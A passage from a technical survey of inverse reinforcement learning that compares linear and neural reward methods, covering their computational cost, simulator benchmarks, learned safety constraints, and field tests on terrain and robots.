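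Worse demonstrators are useful because they visit bad states that good demonstrators avoid. Castro and colleagues describe an expert who always chooses the best of three actions. A reward that treats the other two as equal explains this behaviour perfectly, even if their values differ enormously. They tested their method on a 16 × 16 grid where even rows were better than odd ones, but the optimal policy did not reveal this. With demonstrators of four ranks, the method inferred the preference for even rows, and the resulting policies did at least 20 per cent better than those from Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. The demonstrations were well suited to revealing this preference, since the lower ranks included policies designed to follow the odd rows.

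They also applied the method to taxis in Hangzhou, ranking drivers by the share of the day they spent without a passenger. They used ten drivers from each of three ranks and one feature for each direction of 2,203 road segments. The program was too large for their computers, so they divided the city into areas and solved a separate program for each. The result gave high value to places such as the airport, bus stations and hospitals, and low value to mountain roads. This is plausible, but they did not test whether drivers who followed it would find passengers sooner. Castro wrote the paper in 2011 and posted it unchanged eight years later, with a preface saying it was not fit for review in that form.

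Slack can help identify errors in a ranking, because a demonstrator who needs a lot of slack does not fit the order given by the others. Castro and colleagues found it hard to rank drivers when they tried to learn good routes across the city, and removing the drivers with the most slack greatly improved the preliminary results. A demonstrator with unusual but sound preferences would also need slack, so a person should review these demonstrators before removing them.

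Some demonstrators cannot be ranked. Those who each knew one portal were about equally good, and the useful information was that they were good at different things. Kim and colleagues prove that a common ranking method can then put a mediocre action first when more comparisons involve it. Their example compares the best and the mediocre demonstrators only with the worst one. Adding comparisons between the best and the mediocre would correct the error.

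Ranked demonstrations also allow a direct comparison between linear and neural rewards. T-REX learns a reward from ranked demonstrations, normally with a neural network. Shah and colleagues trained the neural version and a linear one on the same 100 demonstrations per task, and measured the true score of the resulting policies.

| Task | Demonstrations | Linear reward | Neural reward |
|---|---|---|---|
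| Balancing a pole on a cart | 116 | 199 | 199 |
| Lunar lander | 113 | 195 | −171 |
| One-legged hopper | 858 | 2,657 | 1,335 |
| Running "half-cheetah" | 686 | 1,535 | 1,017 |
| Two-legged walker | 891 | 90 | 20 |
| Lunar lander, human players | 173 | −310 | −569 |

The linear reward did at least as well as the network on every task. It used features that the researchers chose for each task, such as the lander's squared speed and tilt, and the products of those features, while the network used only the raw observations. With only 100 demonstrations, this advantage may well explain the result. It was not enough for the walker or for the human players, where both versions scored far below the demonstrators.

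## The cost of computing the weights

The linear and quadratic programs of the previous sections are tractable in the limited sense that a general-purpose solver can find the best weights in polynomial time once the observer has the features, the transition probabilities and the necessary statistics about the expert. This is possible because the programs are convex and their size grows polynomially with the number of states, actions, features and demonstrated maps. The solver can also prove that its answer is optimal.

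The number of states can grow very quickly. *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning* (Piot, Geist and Pietquin, 2014) uses a driving simulator with 729 states, each giving the car's speed and sideways position and the position of the nearest other car. That other car can be in 27 places, so adding a second one would give 19,683 states, and a third would give 531,441. Dong recommends LP and QP solvers for finite problems with known dynamics, and sampling or function approximation for large state spaces.

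### Program sizes on a 100 × 100 grid

A 100 × 100 grid with four actions has 10,000 states and 40,000 state-action pairs. With ten features, the main programs have the following sizes, not counting the requirement that occupancy measures be non-negative:

| Program | Unknowns | Constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell's LP | 10,020 | 60,040 |
| Abbeel and Ng's QP after 30 rounds | 10 | 30 |
| Maximum margin planning QP, one map | 10,011 | 40,001 |
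| Syed and colleagues' LP | 40,001 | 10,010 |

Ng and Russell's linear program has ten weights, ten variables for their absolute values and one gap variable per state. Each state contributes three inequalities that define its gap and three that make the expert's action optimal. Requiring the gap variables to be non-negative would make the second three unnecessary and could halve the program's length.

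For one map, maximum margin planning solves for ten weights, one slack variable and a value for every state. Ratliff and colleagues point out that the number of constraints grows linearly with the number of state-action pairs and training examples. Fifty maps, each with about 10,000 states and four actions per state, would give about 500,000 unknowns and two million constraints.

The number of non-zero coefficients matters too. If Ng and Russell's LP has a separate reward for each state, as in the version by Zhu and colleagues, almost every inequality involves almost every reward, because the expert may eventually reach any square. On the 100 × 100 grid, the LP would have about 600 million non-zero coefficients, or 4.8 gigabytes of memory, compared with about half a million on their 16 × 16 grid. Dong's QP avoids this problem by treating the state values as additional unknowns, so that each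 inequality involves only the squares that an action can reach in one step.

### Planning and feature expectations

Abbeel and Ng's QP is tiny, but every round also requires a new optimal policy and its feature expectations. One way to compute the policy is *value iteration*, which repeatedly updates the value of every state from the values of the states that can follow it. Reaching an accuracy of 0.01 takes about 66 sweeps through the states when the discount factor γ is 0.9 and more than 900 when it is 0.99.

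According to the worst-case bounds that Syed and colleagues give, the work per sweep is proportional to |S|²|A| for planning and k|S|² for evaluating k features one at a time. On the example grid, with four actions and ten features, evaluation therefore takes 2.5 times as much work as planning. When there are many features, computing the policy's occupancy measure takes less work than evaluating them one at a time, because the discounted visits are calculated only once and each feature expectation is then a weighted sum of them.

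The maximum margin planning QP avoids repeated planning, but its solver must find consistent values for every state on every map at once. Ratliff and colleagues observe that this is at least as hard as solving the LP for a single MDP, and that specialised planners can often solve an MDP faster than an LP solver. For example, A* is fast on large maps because it examines the most promising cells first and stops when it has found the best path.

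The subgradient method calls a planner once per map in each step and needs only one map in memory at a time. A hundred steps on 50 maps require 5,000 plans, which would take 50 seconds at 10 milliseconds each. Unlike the solver, the method doesn't prove that its answer is optimal, and the objective can rise from one step to the next.

The algorithms in *Learning to Search*, by Ratliff and colleagues, can adjust the logarithm of the cost and exponentiate the result before planning. This guarantees the positive costs that A* requires, but the cost is then no longer a weighted sum of features.

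### The 2008 timing study

Syed and colleagues measured how much time a single LP saves over repeated planning. They used square grids with four actions, each of which had a 30 per cent chance of sending the agent to a random state. They divided each grid into equal square regions, with one feature per region, and drew a sparse set of true weights at random. The expert was optimal, and every algorithm received the expert's exact feature expectations. They timed each algorithm on an ordinary desktop computer until it found a policy with at least 95 per cent of the expert's value, and averaged the times over ten trials.

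The competing methods were three versions of Syed and Schapire's game method, which computes a new policy in every round. The first computed this policy with value iteration, and the second with *policy iteration*, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. The third used an LP solver. The table gives times in seconds.

| Grid | Regions | Value iteration | Policy iteration | LP in every round | Single LP |
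|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 64 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 47 | 1.5 |
| 48 × 48 | 64 | 61 | 35 | 792 | 8.6 |
| 48 × 48 | 2,304 | 2,321 | 1,402 | 1,128 | 11 |
| 256 × 256 | 64 | 1,874 | 1,470 | 29,989 | 589 |

The single LP was fastest in every test, but its speed advantage depended heavily on the number of features. It was 126 times as fast as the policy-iteration version with 2,304 regions, but only 2.5 to 6.6 times as fast with 64 regions, depending on the size of the grid.

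The likely reason is the time needed to evaluate features. On the 48 × 48 grid, increasing the number of regions from 64 to 2,304 multiplied the number of features by 36 and the policy-iteration version's running time by 40. The version that called an LP solver in every round obtained the occupancy measure directly, and its running time rose by only 43 per cent. If the policy-iteration version had also computed the occupancy measure once per round, much of the 126-fold difference would probably have disappeared.

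The LP's running time also grew far more slowly than its worst-case bound. Syed and colleagues cite a bound for typical solvers that grows as n^3.5, where n is the number of variables or constraints. The 256 × 256 grid has 256 times as many states as the 16 × 16 grid, so the bound allows the time to grow by a factor of about 270 million, but the actual time grew by a factor of about 400.

These times measure how quickly each algorithm found a good policy, not the expert's weights. Zhu and colleagues make a similar distinction when they call the reward a by-product of such methods. Their own LP, which aims to recover the reward, took slightly longer on a 16 × 16 grid despite running on a much newer processor, probably in part because its inequalities are dense.

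### Classification with a penalty on the reward

Piot and colleagues avoid planning by turning the problem into classification. Their algorithm, RCAL (reward-regularised classification for apprenticeship learning), learns a score q(s, a) for each action in each state, and the learner takes the action with the highest score. In each of the N_E recorded states sᵢ, the expert's action eᵢ should beat the others by a margin. The first part of the objective is

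(1/N_E) Σᵢ (max over a of [q(sᵢ, a) + ℓ(sᵢ, a)] − q(sᵢ, eᵢ))

where ℓ is 0 for the expert's action and 1 for any other. This has the same form as the hinge loss in maximum margin planning, but the maximum runs over the actions in one state instead of over all plans. With four actions, the algorithm only has to compare four numbers.

This classifier alone ignores where actions lead. To include that information, Piot and colleagues treat the scores as the long-term values of the actions. The reward for a step is then the action's score minus the discounted best score in the next state. RCAL penalises the absolute size of this reward, averaged over N recorded transitions from sⱼ to sⱼ′ under action aⱼ:

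(λ/N) Σⱼ |q(sⱼ, aⱼ) − γ max over a of q(sⱼ′, a)|

Where the implied reward is zero, an action's score must equal the discounted best score in the state it leads to. The penalty therefore carries information from the states the expert visited to connected states. The transitions can come from any source, including a random policy.

Random outcomes can also increase the penalty, even when an action's score is correct. Suppose an action has no immediate reward and leads with equal probability to a state worth 10 or one worth 0. With γ = 0.9, its correct score is 4.5. The implied reward is then −4.5 if the data record the first state and +4.5 if they record the second, so the average penalty is 4.5λ although the true reward is zero.

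RCAL lacks several advantages of the linear programs. Its penalty is not convex, so the algorithm may stop at a suboptimal solution. Piot and colleagues minimise the objective by *boosting*, which builds the score as a weighted sum of small decision trees. The designer does not have to supply features, but the result is 30 trees instead of a short list of reward weights. The method also assumes that the true reward is zero in most places.

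In the driving simulator, RCAL performed better than the same classifier without the penalty. The gap widened when Piot and colleagues added 100 short recordings of random driving. With those recordings, RCAL did about as well as structured classification IRL, a linear method that used 3,645 features. RCAL also had the best average results on 100 randomly generated MDPs. But the true rewards in both tests were sparse, as the method assumes. Both tests compared only the quality of the policies, so they do not show how much computing time RCAL saves.

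Structured classification IRL, which Klein and colleagues proposed in 2012, keeps the linear reward. It gives each action the score w · μ_E(s, a), where μ_E(s, a) is the vector of feature expectations for taking action a once and then behaving like the expert. The classifier's weights are the reward weights, and fitting them is a convex problem that needs no planner. However, μ_E(s, a) is difficult to estimate for actions the expert never took. The user also has to compute a policy from the learned reward, which failed in the driving tests without random recordings because there was too little data about the effects of other actions.

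### Recorded data and unknown dynamics

Econometricians faced the computational burden of repeated planning before IRL existed. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that economists studying dynamic choices and researchers in entropy-regularised IRL use the same probabilistic model under different names. John Rust's 1987 method solves the whole decision problem again for every trial set of parameters. In 1993 Hotz and Miller avoided this by first estimating how often people choose each action in each state. As in the maximum-entropy model, the observer can use these frequencies to infer the differences in long-term value between actions, and so find the weights without planning. The estimated frequencies are unreliable in states that people rarely visit. In 2019 Adusumilli and Eckardt developed two versions of this approach based on *temporal-difference learning*,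 which estimates values directly from recorded transitions.

Special structure in the dynamics can make the problem convex even when the observer does not know them. *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty* (2026) considers machines whose next state is a linear function of the current state and the control input. Its method estimates the necessary information about the dynamics from recorded data, then solves a convex program without repeated planning. For n state variables and m inputs, the data must provide at least (n + m)(n + m + 1)/2 independent equations. An aircraft with 12 state variables and four inputs would need only 136. The exact result also requires noise-free data.

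Kim and colleagues had to give up the linear program in the general case. If every state-action pair has its own reward, the program has |S||A| + |S| unknowns, or 50,000 on the 100 × 100 grid, and requires the transition probabilities. Their neural version replaces the constraints with penalties and checks the Bellman inequalities only for state-action pairs in the data, so unrecorded actions do not constrain the reward. They do not prove that training converges.

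### Training a neural reward

Neural rewards lead to non-convex problems. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input x by a weight a and then by a weight b, so that the reward is abx. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give the reward x, but their average, (0, 0), gives a reward of zero. In a convex problem, the average of two best solutions would also be a best solution. Larger networks have many such equivalent solutions, and when training stops improving, there is no guarantee that it has found the best reward.

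Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025) describe a further source of instability in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*. Many neural methods are adversarial, meaning they alternate between training a reward to distinguish the expert from the learner and training the learner to maximise that reward. Errors in one disrupt the other, and the outcome is very sensitive to the training settings.

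To make training more stable, Chen and colleagues derive a reward update that never makes the expert's recorded behaviour less likely, provided the learner computes an optimal policy each time. The update maximises an approximation of the likelihood minus a penalty, which is a constant times the largest change in any reward. With four actions, γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, their formula gives a constant of about 280,000. If the largest change is ε, the approximation improves by at most 20ε while the penalty is about 280,000ε, so the best update leaves the rewards unchanged. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the constant is often too large, and their practical algorithm, PIRO, uses a much smaller, adjustable one. The guarantee does not cover PIRO, which also computes its policies only approximately.

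PIRO did well in tests on nine simulated robot tasks, using one expert recording for eight of them and ten for the other. On a task with a four-legged robot, it scored 5,967 on average over five runs, compared with 5,926 for the expert and 991 for AIRL, a widely used adversarial method. On a task in which a robot hand manipulates a pen, however, PIRO scored 254 and the expert 1,063. PIRO was also slower than AIRL, taking between 96 and 178 seconds per iteration, depending on the task, compared with between 5 and 8 seconds. Chen and colleagues argue that PIRO makes up for this by converging faster, but their learning curves are plotted against simulator steps, not seconds.

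These times are not directly comparable with the 589 seconds that the single LP needed on the largest grid, because an LP with one variable per state could not handle such robots. The state of the simulated "half-cheetah" consists of 17 numbers, and dividing each into ten intervals would produce 10¹⁷ states. A designer can still use a linear reward for these tasks and learn the policy with a neural network. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that, with a linear reward, a gradient method reaches the highest possible likelihood if the policy computation is exact. In practice the computation is approximate, so the linear reward alone does not guarantee the best weights.

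The running times also leave out the designer's work. Piot and colleagues warn that choosing features is often an engineering problem in itself, and that a bad choice can lead to very poor performance. A neural reward removes most of this work, but the designer still has to choose the network and its training settings. PIRO has three settings that control the size of each reward update, and Chen and colleagues found that varying them within moderate ranges changed performance little.

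## Tests in simulators where the true reward is known

In a simulator, researchers can define the reward themselves, generate demonstrations from it, hide it from the algorithm and score the algorithm's answer against it. They cannot do this with a human driver, whose true reward is unknown.

### Value, reward error and transfer

A common score is the *expected value difference*

V(π*) − V(π̂)

where π* is the best policy for the true reward, π̂ is the best policy for the inferred reward, and both values use the true reward. Another kind of score compares the two rewards directly, for instance by cosine similarity. In a transfer test, the researchers change the map or the transition probabilities, plan again with the inferred reward and recompute the value difference, without giving the algorithm new demonstrations.

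A method can pass one of these tests and fail another. In the three-route example, suppose the true weights on speed and safety are (0.7, 0.3) and a method infers (0.3, 0.7). Both pairs make C the best route, so the value difference is zero. But the cosine similarity between the two pairs is only 0.72. If C closes, the robot takes B, which has a value of 0.3 under the true weights, instead of A, which has a value of 0.7.

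A policy can perform poorly even when the reward error is small. If the inferred reward is within δ of the true one everywhere, the resulting policy's discounted return can fall short of the optimum by up to 2δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 per step can reduce the return by as much as 2.

### A grid with the right features

Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithm on grids of 128 × 128 cells, where each move had a 30 per cent chance of failing and sending the agent in a random direction. They divided each grid into 64 square regions and gave the algorithm one feature per region. Each region's true weight was zero with probability 0.9, so about six regions carried a reward on average. The nonzero weights were random numbers between 0 and 1, rescaled to add up to 1. The expert followed an optimal policy.

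The tests compared the algorithm with three ways of imitating the expert directly. The first copied the expert's action in any cell where the recordings showed one, and moved at random elsewhere. The other two used a single rule for each region: one chose each action as often as the expert did there, and the other always chose the expert's most frequent action there.

The results cover one to 100,000 recorded trajectories. The IRL algorithm approached the expert's value with only a few trajectories, far fewer than direct imitation needed. With few trajectories, the regional rules did better than cell-by-cell copying, but they never reached the expert's level because a single rule for each 256-cell region is too crude to express the expert's policy.

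The grid has 16,384 cells, and copying the expert works only in those the expert has visited. The IRL algorithm has to estimate only 64 averages, and it can then plan through cells that no recording covers. It also needed far fewer trajectories than the roughly ten million given by Abbeel and Ng's theoretical formula for 64 features, γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 1 and 95 per cent confidence.

The design helped the IRL algorithm in several ways. The true reward was a linear combination of the features, so some choice of weights was certain to be right. The algorithm planned with the true transition probabilities, which the imitators did not use. Abbeel and Ng also scored the best policy in the algorithm's collection, which can be identified only with the true reward. Even so, the algorithm needed more trajectories when irrelevant features were included than when Abbeel and Ng specified which regions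 carried a reward.

### Driving styles without a true reward

Abbeel and Ng's driving test had no true reward. The simulated car travelled at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic. It could drive in any of three lanes or off the road on either side, and because it couldn't slow down, it sometimes had to leave the road to avoid a collision. Five features recorded the car's position across the road, and ten recorded the distance to the nearest car in its lane.

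One of the two researchers demonstrated each of five driving styles for two minutes. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds per style, and the researchers picked one of the resulting policies for each style by inspection. The table covers two of the styles and shows the share of time that the demonstrator and the learned policy spent in each situation. The "nice" driver avoids collisions above all and prefers lanes further to the right, while the "nasty" driver hits as many cars as possible.

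| | Nice, demonstrated | Nice, learned | Nasty, demonstrated | Nasty, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colliding | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.7% | 13.3% |
| Left lane | 13.3% | 9.0% | 6.3% | 10.5% |
| Middle lane | 20.3% | 22.9% | 46.7% | 32.0% |
| Right lane | 59.8% | 60.4% | 47.0% | 57.6% |
| Off the road, right | 6.6% | 7.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Abbeel and Ng judged that the algorithm had qualitatively reproduced every style. The nasty policy shows why this judgement is hard to check. It spent much less time in the middle lane than the demonstrator and hit other cars more often. It outperformed the demonstrator if only collisions mattered, but may have done worse if the demonstrator also cared about the lane. In theory, close feature expectations are enough for similar performance under any linear reward, but here some of them differed by more than ten percentage points.

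### Features that do not fit the reward

In *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010) tested rewards that depend on combinations of the given features. Their simulated drivers could travel at one to four times the speed of traffic. The "lawful" driver went fast except in the right lane, and the "outlaw" went fast except near police cars.

A weighted sum of simple features cannot express the outlaw's rule. It can reward speed and penalise being near the police, but the speed bonus is the same everywhere. A large penalty makes the car keep away from police cars but does not reward it for slowing down beside one.

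Levine and colleagues proposed FIRL, an algorithm that builds logical combinations of features, such as "high speed and police nearby", and keeps those relevant to the demonstrated policy. They compared it with Abbeel and Ng's method, maximum margin planning and MMPBoost, an extension of maximum margin planning. MMPBoost trains decision trees to distinguish states on the demonstrated path from states on the planner's path, then adds the trees to the reward as features.

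| | Lawful: wrong actions | Lawful: feature distance | Lawful: speed | Outlaw: wrong actions | Outlaw: feature distance | Outlaw: speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 0 | 2.41 | 0% | 0 | 2.38 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.31 | 24.2% | 0.027 | 2.38 |
| MMPBoost, started from one speed feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.41 | 24.8% | 0.073 | 2.54 |
| MMPBoost | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.07 | 26.7% | 0.090 | 1.06 |
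| Maximum margin planning | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.07 | 27.2% | 0.096 | 1.06 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.05 | 39.3% | 0.164 | 1.06 |
| Random policy | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.05 | 41.4% | 0.184 | 1.05 |

"Feature distance" is the distance between the policy's feature expectations and the expert's. Abbeel and Ng's method did little better than a random policy on this measure, which is surprising because the algorithm is designed to reduce that distance. The test may have used a single policy or a different stretch of road, whereas the algorithm's guarantee covers only the final mixture of policies in the environment where the demonstrations were given.

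Methods with similar shares of wrong actions can drive very differently. In the lawful case, maximum margin planning got only about four percentage points more actions wrong than FIRL, but its car drove at less than half the speed. A matching average speed can also be misleading. The version of MMPBoost that started from one speed feature matched the lawful driver's average exactly, but in the videos it sometimes sped in the right lane, the one thing this driver avoids.

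Adding nonlinear features did not help by itself, since ordinary MMPBoost did no better than linear maximum margin planning. Levine and colleagues blame the many irrelevant features, which MMPBoost cannot discard. The more successful version started from a single feature they already knew was important.

### Gaussian-process and neural rewards

In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011) replaced the weighted sum of features with a Gaussian process. Their method, GPIRL, predicts similar rewards for states with similar features, learns how much each feature matters, and uses the maximum-entropy model of the expert. The fitting problem is not convex, so they restarted the search from several random points to avoid poor local optima.

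One test used Objectworld, a 32 × 32 grid with coloured objects scattered at random. The reward is positive in cells that are both within three steps of colour 1 and within two steps of colour 2, negative in cells that are only within three steps of colour 1, and zero elsewhere. The features either give the distance to the nearest object of each colour or indicate whether that distance is below some threshold.

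No weighted sum of these features can equal the true reward, because in any such sum, moving closer to colour 2 changes the reward by the same amount whether or not colour 1 is nearby. Under the true reward, moving closer to colour 2 turns a penalty into a bonus near colour 1 and has no effect elsewhere.

With 16 or more demonstrations of eight steps each, the rewards GPIRL learned produced policies as good as those from the true reward, including on new grids. The linear maximum-entropy method improved with more data but never matched GPIRL. On the highway task with police cars, when the features were thresholds, GPIRL was only modestly better than earlier methods on the training road but much better on new roads. The earlier methods' rewards fit the training behaviour using the wrong features.

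Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a neural network with two hidden layers. They trained it by backpropagating the difference between how often the expert visits each state and how often the model predicts a visit. With a single linear output and no hidden layers, this is the ordinary linear maximum-entropy method. On Objectworld, the network matched GPIRL but needed more demonstrations. It was also slightly more prone to overfitting when they added irrelevant colours.

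The network's advantage appeared in a harder test, Binaryworld, where every cell is red or blue. A cell's reward is positive if exactly four of the nine cells in its 3 × 3 neighbourhood are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. The features are the colours of those nine cells. Under a linear reward, the average reward of neighbourhoods with a given number of blue cells changes by the same amount with each additional blue cell, so the linear method could not recover this pattern. The network recovered it accurately, while GPIRL needed many more demonstrations because it is built on the assumption that similar neighbourhoods have similar rewards.

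In another test, the network received only the objects or colours in each cell and had to learn the spatial features itself. With enough demonstrations, its performance approached that of the version with ready-made features. Wulfmeier and colleagues note that it could not have done better, because they had computed the true reward from those features.

Jin, Damianou and colleagues (2015), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process*, stacked two Gaussian processes, so that the first learns features and the second computes the reward from them. On both grids (Objectworld and Binaryworld) and the highway, their method came closer to the true reward than the linear methods, which included maximum margin planning and, on Objectworld, Syed and Schapire's game method. On Binaryworld, ordinary GPIRL did well in the training world but clearly worse than the deeper model in new worlds.

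These results leave open whether the problem is the linear form or the list of features. Two extra features, "exactly four blue" and "exactly five blue", would make Binaryworld's reward linear. Choi and Kim, in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested this idea by keeping the linear reward and learning which logical combinations to use as features. In their Objectworld, the true reward was +1 near both colours and −2 near colour 1 only. Their method found four features:

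| Learned feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Near colour 1 and near colour 2 | 8.61 |
| Near colour 1 but not near colour 2 | −11.53 |
| Near colour 1, not near colour 2, and less than 9 from colour 3 | −7.29 |
| At least 9 from colour 3 | 0.51 |

Colour 3 has no effect on the true reward. Where colour 3 is less than 9 away, the learned penalty is −18.82, or 2.2 times the bonus, which is close to the true ratio of 2. Further away, the ratio falls to 1.2. A reader can therefore see that the learned reward has roughly the right structure but is wrongly influenced by colour 3. FIRL used 21 features for the same task. When the expert was optimal, Choi and Kim's method performed about as well as GPIRL on Objectworld and slightly worse on the highway. When the expert acted at random a fifth of the time, it did better than GPIRL on Objectworld. Linear rewards can therefore compete with Gaussian processes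 when they are given the right combinations of features.

The results for margin methods are harder to interpret. Levine and colleagues also ran Abbeel and Ng's projection variant, maximum margin planning, the game method and two boosted methods, and all did worse than linear maximum entropy. But most of the demonstrations came from the maximum-entropy model, which makes random mistakes, and the rest came from human drivers. The margin methods were therefore tested with an imperfect expert as well as an inadequate list of features. The comparison between GPIRL and linear maximum entropy is easier to interpret because both use the same model of the expert.

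The later studies are not fully independent evidence either, because Choi and Kim took the methods they compared against from Levine and colleagues' published code, and Jin and colleagues did the same for their Objectworld tests. *CWAE-IRL* (2019), which used other code, reports that linear maximum entropy failed completely on a 10 × 10 Objectworld. A Bayesian method without a linear reward failed just as badly there, so the linear form cannot be the only cause.

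### Transferring safety rules

A different problem arises when the expert obeys a rule that no reward can express. Suppose a driver cares only about speed but may take the fastest route, A, on at most half of all days because it is unsafe. The driver takes A on half the days and C, the next fastest, on the rest. Any reward that makes this behaviour optimal must value A and C equally. Always taking A is then also optimal, even though it breaks the rule.

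Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* that such cases exist for any reward an IRL method could return, including one represented by a neural network. Abbeel and Ng's mixture avoids the problem in the original environment, because the only mixture that matches this driver's feature expectations takes A exactly half the time.

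Lindner and colleagues' method, CoCoRL, uses the same geometry. It collects the feature expectations of several safe demonstrators, who may have different goals, and allows only policies whose feature expectations lie in their convex hull. If each safety constraint limits the expected total of a cost that is linear in the features, every policy in the hull is also safe. A planner can then maximise any new reward within the hull.

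They compared CoCoRL with three ways of using IRL:

- averaging the rewards inferred from all demonstrators
- inferring a separate reward for each demonstrator plus a penalty that all of them share
- inferring only the shared penalty, with the demonstrators' true rewards given

The main results use maximum entropy. Lindner and colleagues also adapted Ng and Russell's linear program to all three, and report qualitatively similar results.

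The first tests used 10 × 10 grids with 20 goals and 10 cells that the agent could visit only a limited number of times on average. They compared CoCoRL with IRL methods in the original setting, with new goals, and with different dynamics, where the chance of a random action fell from 20 per cent in training to zero. Across 100 random trials, CoCoRL's policies were consistently safe. None of the IRL methods learned safe policies in any of the three settings, though they came closest in the original one.

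The second test was a simulated road junction. To test transfer, Lindner and colleagues gave the methods demonstrations of left and right turns, then required the car to drive straight on. In another version, they replaced cautious surrounding drivers with aggressive ones. The IRL policies usually avoided crashes but violated speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with the reward. Violations became much more frequent when the penalty was combined with a new reward, probably because the penalty was no longer the right size, which is the scale ambiguity described earlier. CoCoRL stayed safe, but it needed about 200 demonstrations to perform well, and when its optimiser found no acceptable policy, the car stopped before the junction.

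### What the usual set-up favours

Linear methods do best in tests that give them exactly the right features. Abbeel and Ng did this by using regions as features, and Syed and colleagues used the same design for their timing study. Zhu and colleagues gave each state its own reward, which can represent any reward that depends only on the state. None of these tests can show how much a missing feature hurts performance. The experts were also optimal, which particularly helps margin methods, and the grids were small enough for exact planning with known transition probabilities.

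Objectworld, Binaryworld and the police task are biased in the other direction, because Levine and colleagues say they deliberately chose tasks that are hard for linear rewards. They expect linear maximum entropy to perform about as well as GPIRL when the designer already has features that make the reward linear. In both groups of tests, the researchers who wrote the reward also chose the features, so they decided in advance whether a linear reward could succeed. To find out how often designers choose adequate features, one person would have to write the reward and another choose the features without seeing it.

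Researchers still use small grids, but to answer different questions. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) used 100 random 8 × 8 grids, with a separate random reward in each cell and five demonstrations of five steps. Their method, QVIRL, estimates a probability distribution over rewards, so knowing the true reward also lets them check whether the method's stated uncertainty is accurate. QVIRL's 90 per cent intervals contained the true reward in 90 per cent of cells, compared with 52 per cent for AVRIL, an earlier method that uses neural networks. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an optimal one 100, QVIRL scored 71 and AVRIL −22.

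Bajgar and colleagues also tested QVIRL in lunar lander and highway simulators and two Atari games, but did not compare it with a linear reward on designer-chosen features. Shah and colleagues compared linear and neural rewards, but their simulators have published scoring rules, so anyone choosing features can look up what the true reward depends on.

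## Use on real terrain, robots and roads

In field tests, researchers compare the robot's routes with routes people chose, or measure how well the robot drives and how much tuning the method saves. A good result shows that the weights are useful for planning, but not that the expert used the same weights.

### Satellite images and laser scans

Ratliff and colleagues first tested maximum margin planning on maps divided into square cells, with A* as the planner. In one experiment, all the features came from a satellite image. They sorted its colours into five classes and added blurred versions of the resulting maps, so that each cell's features also reflected its surroundings. They trained the planner on one example route in one region and then used it to plan in a separate region.

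The planner learned from two different example routes, one that followed a road and one that left the road to hide among trees. After learning from the first, it followed roads in the new region, and after the second it kept to the trees. The evidence is only qualitative, consisting of pictures of the routes and cost maps.

For the second experiment, a helicopter scanned the area with a laser. The features included the average and spread of each cell's elevation, reflectance and colour. Outside the training area, the planned routes often matched the teacher's, and where they differed, they still kept to roads and avoided buildings and grass. These findings too come from inspecting pictures, but Ratliff and colleagues also compared the method with two alternatives.

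One method was a classifier that predicted the next move from the same local features plus the distance and direction of the goal. It typically predicted 70 to 85 per cent of moves correctly, but its routes matched the examples poorly. If errors were independent, a classifier with 85 per cent accuracy would get 20 moves in a row right only 4 per cent of the time.

The other alternative was to label regions as low, medium or high cost and fit a cost function to the labels. The trainer knew the planner well, revised the labels after watching the results, and had already seen the cost maps from maximum margin planning. The new maps looked right, but the planned routes were significantly worse. The choice of route depends on how many cells of road cost as much as one cell of grass, and a label such as "medium" doesn't specify that. Ratliff and colleagues plotted the loss on new regions for maximum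 margin planning and for the hand-labelled costs, and reported that the classifier's loss was much larger than either. Maximum margin planning has an advantage on this measure because it trains on the same loss.

### Building features and stretching the costs

Feature selection is one of roboticists' most frequent complaints about machine learning, according to *Maximum Margin Planning (MMP)*, a project page by Ratliff, Bagnell and colleagues. In *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues introduced MMPBoost, which builds some features automatically. It trains classifiers to distinguish the planner's path from the demonstrated one and uses their outputs as new features. The cost function is still a weighted sum of features, but nobody chose the new ones for their meaning.

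One test compared linear maximum margin planning with MMPBoost on greyscale overhead images, using only the brightness of each cell, five blurred copies of the image and a constant. The linear method produced an almost uniform cost map, so the planner took straight lines. MMPBoost matched human routes well on a new image, and its first new feature was largely a road detector. It also outperformed the linear method even when the linear method had extra features hand-designed for these images. Levine and colleagues point out one weakness of MMPBoost, which is that its classifiers ignore all of the map except the human's path and the planner's path.

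In another test, MMPBoost learned local obstacle avoidance from 301 examples of a person driving a large robot by remote control. Each example covered the next 10 metres of the route. After a few rounds, its average loss was clearly lower than that of a cost function engineers had tuned over weeks of field testing. In one case, the engineered system would have turned off a narrow path to cut through dense woods, while the learned costs kept the robot on the path. But Ratliff and colleagues appear to have measured the loss on the training examples, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the learned costs would perform on new terrain.

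LEARCH, the family of algorithms in *Learning to Search*, treats the whole cost function as the unknown. In each round, Ratliff and colleagues label the cells on the planner's path +1 and those on the demonstrated path −1. They fit a regression function to these labels and add a small multiple of it to the logarithm of the cost. This procedure is called *functional gradient descent*, because each step changes a function instead of a list of weights. In the simplest version the regression function is linear, and the cost of a cell is

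exp(w · φ)

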